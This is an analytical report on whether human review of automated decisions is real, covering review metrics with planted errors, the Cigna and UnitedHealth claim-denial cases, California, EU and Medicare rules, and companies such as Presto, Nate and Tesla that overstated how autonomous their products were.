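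A test case makes the sender do much of the verification, because the sender has to find an input that triggers the fault, and no input will trigger an imaginary one. Requiring one would have exposed the faked debugger session straight away, because the maintainers could have run the file and seen that it didn't crash curl. A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could use the fault, and an engineer must still judge how serious it is, write a fix and have someone review the fix. Mozilla also has paid security staff and was dealing with one known group of researchers, whereas anybody who opens an account can send a report to curl. A small project that insisted on test cases would get rid of invented flaws, but it could still receive more reports of real ones than it has time to handle.

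### Measuring whether review still works

The company in He and colleagues' study had precise figures for output but only indirect ones for review. An organisation can measure review more directly in four ways, though each can mislead when used alone.

Queue age is how long items have been waiting for a decision. It rises when work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it. If 100 changes arrive each day and reviewers handle 90, the backlog grows by 10 a day, and after nine days a new arrival waits a full day. But a queue also shrinks if items stop joining it, and this happened at the company. For the slowest tenth of merged pull requests, the time from first edit to merging rose to at least 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests that a person had commented on, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.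 A manager who saw only the overall figure could have concluded that reviewers had caught up. Queue age therefore needs to be reported separately for items that get a full review, together with the share of items that do.

Time per item shows whether reviewers had enough time to review thoroughly. If the company's reviewers spent the same total hours as before on twice as many pull requests, each 1.7 times as long, their time per changed line would have fallen by about 70%. A drop that large is a warning, but a shorter time can also be a real gain in efficiency, as it was for the law students who used the Default Assistant. Recorded times are also unreliable when people leave a file open while they are away.

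The override rate is the share of the agent's outputs that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero can mean either that the agent is excellent or that reviewers are inattentive, so the rate needs to be compared with an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Suppose specialists recheck a random sample and find errors in 10% of the agent's outputs, while reviewers override 3%. Even if every override was justified, reviewers are catching at most three errors in ten.

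The most direct measure is the detection rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, as in Anthropic's experiment and Microsoft's phishing trial. An organisation has to plant errors because natural ones are too rare to give a reliable rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items of which 20 are defective, the same proportion as in the benefits office. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

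Planting 20 errors gives a better but still imprecise estimate. If reviewers catch 16, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. With 100 planted errors and 80 caught, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. An organisation can plant 100 errors over several months, and should spread them across the working day, since Anthropic's testers became much less attentive as a session went on.

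The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed, which a revert rate cannot provide. If reviewers catch a share *d* of the planted errors and find *C* real ones in a month, there were about *C*/*d* real errors in total. A team that catches 40% of planted errors and finds 12 real ones probably received about 30 real errors and missed about 18.

The estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant obvious mistakes, which makes reviewers look better than they are. Defects that reviewers missed in the past are a better source. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, but a planted fault in a pull request is real code, so somebody has to make sure it never reaches customers. Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which items are involved. If managers use the results to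 rank individuals, reviewers have a reason to warn each other about suspicious items, and the measured rate will rise without anyone reading more carefully.

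## Insurance denials and the laws that require a human decision

According to former employees, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals of hundreds of thousands of claims without seeing the patients' records. Many states already required a doctor's review before an insurer could refuse a claim on medical grounds, but at Cigna this review was nominal. Lawmakers in California and Europe have since tried several ways to ensure that a person actually makes the decision.

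### Denials signed in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former staff to describe a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. More than a decade ago, a team led by Alan Muney listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. A program compares each claim with the list. If the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, the program marks the claim for refusal as not medically necessary and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to rule on claims. The medical directors signed these refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

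Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors over the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period.

PxDx is much simpler than an AI agent. It only checks pairs of codes against a table that people wrote. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims it sent them lacked even the patient's race and gender, so a doctor who disagreed with the table would have had no information to support a different decision.

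Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor looked at his records and upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer outside the company read his medical record and found the test justified. A human reviewer who reads the file can therefore still get the decision wrong if they only apply the insurer's rule again.

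Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that claims with the correct diagnosis codes are approved automatically. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect" but declined to give details. It also pointed out that PxDx operates after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient receives care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputed that the system was meant to speed up payment, because Cigna had been paying these claims before it built the system.

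The duty to have a doctor review refusals protected patients with small claims, even when no doctor looked at their claims, because it made refusing expensive. In a conventional refusal, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the claims on the PxDx list were for about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them. PxDx removed this protection by removing most of the expense of refusing.

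In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 a claim, and it went on to add the test. If a nurse and a doctor had reviewed each refusal at a cost of, say, $200, the reviews would have cost nearly $3.6 million, more than the estimated saving. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, so even if every appeal had succeeded, it would have kept about 95% of the saving, before the cost of handling the appeals.

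Regulators and courts have not settled whether this was legal. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system said the team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members in California sued in federal court, arguing that the company had failed to conduct the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state regulations require. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

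### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A second American case involves a statistical prediction and a much larger sum per patient. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy, although his therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports that, according to the complaint, his family paid about $150,000 for his care in the last year of his life. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group.

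The patients had bought Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages care after hospital stays. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in care by comparing them with a database of about six million others.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of a doctor's judgment and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from it. They also allege that staff could not show the reports to patients or their doctors, which would have left patients unable to check the estimate against their own condition. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, naviHealth's internal documents set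 a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients. Even then, an employee who let one patient stay five days longer than predicted would have had to cut nearly five days from other patients' stays.

A naviHealth spokesperson said in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* (2023) that nH Predict was "a guide" for informing providers about the care a patient might need, and that nobody used it to decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, deal with patients and facilities. They may approve care but not refuse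 it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says these physicians decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

On paper this is a careful division of work, because one person can approve a stay but only a doctor can refuse it. However, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay should continue, although the company says the coordinator ultimately decides the schedule. Payment can end at any review, so a short prediction could lead to an earlier review and an earlier refusal without any doctor seeing the number. The doctor would then decide independently, but the software would have influenced when that decision was made.

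#### What the court has allowed

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two of the plaintiffs' seven claims proceed. Federal law takes precedence over state law on how Medicare Advantage insurers decide coverage, so Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims that would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's decisions or methods were reasonable. The dismissed claims included those under state laws on unfair insurance practices.

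The surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that accompanies a contract. They rest on a promise in UnitedHealthcare's policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim wrote that a court could resolve them by asking only whether the company did what its documents described. UnitedHealth could have avoided this argument by describing the process differently, but a law requiring a human decision would bind it whatever the policy said.

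Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four stages of appeal before suing. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling so that no case could reach a court. At this stage a judge must treat such allegations as true, so his decision does not establish that the company did these things.

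In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they need (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, along with records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care after hospital stays. It doesn't have to disclose the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the tool and a new organisation to review claims arrived at the same time, the increase can't show which of them caused it.

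The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, as well as for the care they lost. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), their lawyers argue that the price included a claims review that members did not receive. On this theory, UnitedHealth would owe money even to a member whose refusal was medically correct, because the member paid for a person's judgment. UnitedHealth's defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to add this defence, which was not in its first answer to the amended complaint.

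The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group still denies the allegations, most recently in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of other members, and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. She has since extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others.

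### Reserving the decision to a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software, but a tool may not base its conclusion solely on data about a group of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

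The rule on group data seems aimed at tools like nH Predict, which estimates one patient's needs from the records of others. The duty to consider the patient's history would be hard to meet with PxDx, because the doctors did not have that history. The law covers PxDx even though it is only a table, because it applies to algorithms and other software as well as AI.

California law had long allowed only a doctor or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 adds rules on what that person must consider and what the software must not do, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Even if an insurer put the patient's record on the screen beside the software's conclusion, a hurried doctor could still sign within seconds. To prove a violation, a regulator would need records of how long each file was open.

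SB 1120 also has limited reach. By Tunheim's reasoning, federal law would override it for Medicare Advantage plans, since it regulates how insurers reach coverage decisions. Federal law also exempts employers' self-funded health plans from most state insurance rules. Medscape reports that separate federal rules prohibit Medicare Advantage plans from relying on an algorithm instead of the individual's circumstances, and require a physician to review any refusal based on medical necessity. In 2024 guidance, Medicare's administrators added that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end payment based on the prediction alone.

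### Treating the score as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and they consider the relevant data.

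The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related evasion in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a borrower will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain and erase it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions. The bank couldn't explain the score because it had not calculated it.

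The court ruled that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, neither SCHUFA nor the lender would have owed the applicant the law's protections. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Under this approach, a judge looks at what happens to people with a given score, and a bank employee's involvement after the scoring doesn't by itself settle whether the decision was automated.

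In an insurance case, a court applying the same test would look at how often doctors kept approving payment for patients whose predicted stay had ended. If they almost never did, the court might treat the prediction as the refusal. A European insurer using something like PxDx would have an even weaker defence, since the data protection rules cover any automated processing.

The ruling doesn't define "strongly". Even conscientious staff would follow a very accurate score in nearly every case, so, as with a low override rate, close agreement with the score doesn't show whether they reviewed each case properly. The regulation also allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. A patient could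 therefore successfully argue that no person had really decided, and receive only another review by the same company.

### Duties to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates how people oversee high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires vendors to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

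Article 26 requires the people overseeing an AI system to have the authority to do so, which the other laws largely leave out. If the allegations about discipline at naviHealth are true, its coordinators had the information to disagree with the prediction but not the authority. An insurer that punished staff for departing from its software could hardly argue that it had given them authority to oversee it. The article's effect on caseloads is less certain. An inspector might conclude that the "necessary support" it requires includes enough time, but the Act sets no figure.

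Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output critically and still reasoned worse when the advice was flawed. A company could meet a duty to make reviewers aware of the bias without reducing it much.

The Act might not apply to either American system if a European insurer adopted it. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on benefits and healthcare services. It doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decision to refuse a claim. PxDx might also fall outside the Act because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. An insurer refusing claims from a table might therefore have none of the duties, all of which would apply to the benefits office in the earlier example.

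### Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, seldom requires approval before treatment. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, it required fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026, Medicare's administrators began a six-year pilot that extends these reviews to selected treatments in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments, which the administrators consider prone to waste or fraud, include skin substitutes, nerve-stimulator implants and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

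Technology companies use AI to help assess the requests. Software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work.

The payment scheme puts pressure on the clinician, who works on behalf of a vendor that earns more when refusals produce more savings. The pilot's administrators can audit decisions and doctors can resubmit refused requests, which may discourage careless refusals. But although the law specifies who must decide, that person still works for a company with an interest in the decision, as Cigna's medical directors did.

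The pilot can't show how much clinicians contribute, because every refusal goes through one. To find out, the administrators would have to record the software's own conclusions on a sample of requests, without acting on them, and compare those conclusions and the clinicians' decisions with the decisions of independent doctors.

### Whether a required reviewer changes the outcome

Most of the existing evidence comes from appeals. It shows what happens when someone reconsiders a refusal, but only a small share of patients appeal. The table gives the published figures, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

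| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | about 0.2% | about 90% | about 0.2% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | about 12% | more than 80% | about 10% |
| PxDx, by Cigna's own estimate | 5% | not published | unknown |

The claim, common in news coverage, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the first row. The figure covers only refusals that patients appealed. For every 100,000 refusals, about 200 patients would have appealed and 180 would have won, and nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals may be much lower. It could still be high, since frail patients may give up on good cases.

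A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the original decision was careless. The patient's doctor may have sent documents that were missing the first time. And if UnitedHealth paid late-stage claims to keep them out of court, as the plaintiffs allege, some reversals would reflect legal tactics rather than the merits of the claim.

Even with these reservations, the second row is evidence against relying on a required reviewer alone. In 2023, Medicare already required insurers to have a physician or other qualified professional review refusals based on medical necessity, but insurers reversed more than 300,000 refusals that year when patients appealed. In a letter to Cigna, which ProPublica reported, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers argued that similar reversal rates among Cigna's customers would mean those customers were paying for care their contracts covered.

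By contrast, if the law had forced Cigna to spend $200 on each refusal of a nerve test, the company would have had a financial reason to pay all 17,800 claims. The effect of requiring a human decision may therefore depend less on the reviewer's judgment than on how much the insurer has to spend on the review. This protection works best for small claims. A month in a nursing facility costs many times more than a review, so an insurer could pay for a thorough review and still profit from refusing.

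### Who benefits from the signature

Ben Green argues that laws like these can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. From research on how people use algorithms, Green concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

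Cigna's case fits the argument well, although Cigna is a private company. The doctor's signature let the company treat a table's output as a medical judgment, and its lawyers approved this. California's AB 316 now prevents defendants from avoiding blame by claiming that an AI system acted autonomously, but an insurer with a doctor's name on every letter would not need that defence.

Green's view of what people can do is too pessimistic for some settings. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial, who had the images, the training and the freedom to disagree, overruled thousands of top scores and were nearly always right. Repealing the requirements would also remove the rule the Cigna plaintiffs rely on. Rather than leave the decision to the software, Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show with evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public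 review before using the algorithm.

Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone describes what happens to the person who signs. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in control of an aircraft they seldom flew by hand, made fatal mistakes. Public accounts focused more on the pilots than on a design that had left them out of practice.

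ProPublica published the names of Cigna medical directors and the number of claims each had refused, while the executives who designed and approved the system received less personal scrutiny. Cigna also sent these doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. If the allegations about naviHealth are right, its coordinators risked their jobs if they departed from the prediction, even though they would have been the obvious people to blame for relying on it.

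The comparison is limited because the pilots had only minutes to understand an emergency, while a medical director had months to notice that they were signing refusals without reading the files, and could have objected. A doctor's licence carries a duty that still applies when an employer makes it inconvenient. The plaintiffs in both cases have sued the companies and not the doctors, so any legal cost will fall on the organisations that designed the process.

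A law could answer Elish's objection by making the insurer liable for a refusal no matter who signed it, and by protecting staff who overrule the software. A regulator could answer Green's by requiring the insurer to slip wrongly refused claims into its doctors' queues and report how many they catch before it may rely on their review.

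## Companies that claimed more autonomy than they had

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company in California, told investors that its software took drive-through orders without people, when workers abroad were entering most or all of the orders that went through its own technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found the claim unlawful, and its case didn't depend on any order being wrong. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is based on the opposite claim, a promise that people make the coverage decisions.

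### The people taking the orders

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto earned most of its money from tablets that let diners pay at the table. In 2021 it began preparing to go public by merging with Ventoux, a listed company that existed only to merge with another business. Presto presented itself to investors as having a fast-growing AI product, Presto Voice. It raised $55.5 million by selling shares alongside the merger in September 2022, and another $9.5 million in May 2023. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested this account.

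From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in a restaurant ran on speech software that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Presto called the software "our technology" and said too little about Hi Auto for investors to see how much it depended on that company.

In September 2022, Presto began installing a system of its own. Software converted the customer's speech to text and displayed it to a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation aloud. The system could not process any order without a worker. Yet in five documents filed with the SEC between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking.

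In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants. It could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders. Most restaurants using Presto's own technology kept the original version until at least December 2023.

Presto's executives called these workers "humans in the loop", but the original version did not propose anything for them to approve. It transcribed the customer's words, and the worker decided what the customer wanted and acted on it. Calling that worker a supervisor of the AI would also overstate what the AI did.

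### What the 95% counted

In presentations to investors, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. In January 2023, it also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, although both terms suggest that nobody was involved in those orders. An order typed in entirely by a worker in the Philippines counted as completed without intervention if nobody at the restaurant had to take over.

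The rate is useful to a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often the system will interrupt the staff. An investor has more reason to ask whether Presto will have to hire more workers for every new restaurant, which the rate doesn't show. With the original version, the rate could have reached 100% without the software completing any orders by itself.

In December 2023, Presto disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% by its own definition, and that only certain locations reached 95%. Restaurant staff were stepping in on about 15 orders in 100, three times as many as the headline figure of 95% implied. The earlier figures from Presto's largest customer were for Hi Auto's technology, and Presto had not independently checked them.

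Several Presto executives objected at the time. In October 2022, one told colleagues to avoid the term "automation rate" with customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023, another complained that the company was telling investors its AI was more than 95% accurate "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto did not correct its claims until it learned that the SEC was investigating.

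Presto corrected its claims over three filings. In October 2023, it disclosed that workers elsewhere "enter, review, validate and correct orders", without saying how many orders they entered and how many they only checked. In November, it said that more than 70% of orders needed a worker. In December, it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that at most locations every order needed a worker.

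The November filing surprised an analyst who covered Presto's shares. The analyst had understood the published rates to count any human involvement, and would have considered the true extent of that involvement when rating the shares. The SEC used this as evidence that the statements were material, meaning a reasonable investor would have thought them important.

### The violations and the absence of a fine

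The SEC found that Presto had violated the following provisions:

- Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits a company from obtaining money in a sale of securities through untrue or misleading statements of material fact. Negligence is enough, so the SEC did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone.
- Section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 13a-11 require listed companies to file reports, including whatever further information is necessary to keep them from misleading readers.
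- Rule 13a-15(a) requires companies to have procedures for making sure that the information in those reports is accurate.

Presto had no established process for writing, reviewing or approving its reports, and nobody there was formally responsible for their accuracy. That may help explain why the executives' objections had so little effect, even though several people knew the figures were misleading.

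The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but did not fine it, citing the company's cooperation, corrective steps and financial condition. The summary published by the SEC (2025) mentions only the first two, but Presto's financial condition was probably important. The company had warned in February 2024 that it might not survive, and Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares that August. A fine would also have hurt the misled investors who still owned shares. A financially healthier company might not be treated the same way.

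### Pure AI and the warning to restaurants

In 2024, before the settlement, Presto announced a test of a version without remote workers. It called the product Presto Voice with Pure AI and described it as "autonomous", meaning that the software completed an order without a worker entering or approving it. If the software detected that it could not finish, it passed the customer to a restaurant employee. Presto did not respond when Restaurant Dive asked how it had improved the technology enough to do without the remote workers.

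Gee Lefevre, Presto's interim chief executive, gave a partial explanation in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. Presto had changed the confidence settings so that the software kept trying for longer before a remote worker stepped in. Lefevre believed that the workers had been intervening too often, which made the AI look less capable than it was and kept it from learning from unusual orders.

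If he was right, the 70% figure partly measured the workers' habits. But changing the setting would have raised the share of orders completed without help even if the software had not improved, just as the benefits office could close more files by moving its threshold. Mistakes that a remote worker would have prevented could then have reached the customer.

Presto warned the restaurants in the test that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first and then improve quickly. A restaurant with that warning could decline to take part, start at a quiet branch or have an employee listen in. Presto's earlier claims would have given restaurants no reason to take such precautions. Lefevre also said he wanted the sales team to set "real expectations of what this can and can't do".

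The warning, as reported, included no numbers, so a manager couldn't tell how many more orders would be wrong. Lefevre later said that Pure AI's efficiency was "significantly higher" than the version with remote workers, but declined to give figures. He did not say whether efficiency meant speed, labour or accuracy.

### Nate's automated checkout

Prosecutors in New York allege a similar gap at Nate, whose app promised to buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app completed purchases "without human intervention", apart from some unusual cases. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. They also allege that Saniger restricted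 access to a dashboard showing the rate and told employees the data was a trade secret.

Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a less extreme estimate from 2022, when sources said people had handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021. The two accounts may differ partly because Nate also began using bots (simple automated programs) that autumn. Purchases completed by bots were automated, but not by the AI that Saniger had allegedly described to investors.

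Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Unlike the SEC in its case against Presto, prosecutors must prove that he intended to deceive, so the hidden dashboard could be important evidence. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) describes a parallel civil case, in which the regulator says he raised over $42 million and asks the court to make him repay his gains and bar him from serving as an officer or director. In the latest reported step in the criminal case, he pleaded not guilty, and he was free on a $250,000 bond in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

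### Tesla's product names

Tesla sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although an alert driver has to supervise them. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, ruled that the names were misleading and broke state law. Tesla had also claimed on its website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The case concerned advertising, so the DMV did not have to show that the wording had caused a crash.

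The judge who heard the case proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV left the manufacturing licence in place and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

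Tesla has also asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the ruling, the latest reported step in the dispute (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, February 2026). In a filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they didn't make the car autonomous. The court may therefore have to decide whether warnings can correct a misleading name. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge in the DMV case described Tesla's wording as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

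In a second case, a jury in August 2025 found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award as $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

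The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough to conclude both that the driver had been misled about the safety of Autopilot and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The verdict therefore can't be attributed to the Autopilot name alone. Tesla blames the crash on the driver's recklessness. The Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla on the punitive damages, arguing that they are unlawful because the jury held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

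### Liability without a malfunction

A claim that a system works without people is a statement of fact, like a claim about how many factories a company owns. An investor may buy shares because of it, a restaurant may schedule fewer staff, and a driver may look away from the road. If the claim is false, the company may be liable for misleading them even when the system produces good results.

Presto's remote workers probably made its food orders more accurate. In January 2022, one executive wrote that with people involved "accuracy is not a major concern". But investors were paying for a product that would reduce the need for labour, and Presto's claim to offer one was false because it relied on these workers to keep orders accurate.

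Regulators and private claimants have to prove different things. The SEC had to find that Presto's statements were misleading and material, and it didn't calculate any investor's loss in its order. Private claimants often have to show that the statement reached them and influenced what they did. In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers over "Full Self-Driving" because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. It may therefore be easier for a regulator to act against a misleading web page than for thousands of buyers to sue over it together.

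The victims in the Florida case argue that they were hurt because the driver relied on what Tesla said, although they had never relied on it themselves. A deployer faces a similar risk if it repeats a vendor's claim to its own staff and they check less as a result. Experiments on staff expectations can measure this effect. California's AB 316 also bars companies from using the autonomy they advertised as a defence against liability.

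### How to define an autonomy rate

An autonomy rate should be the share of all cases that the system completed without anyone entering, approving or correcting any part of the work. This includes the vendor's contractors and the deployer's staff, wherever they are. Published figures can be misleading if they leave out some of the people who did the work, exclude some cases, or count wrong results as successes.

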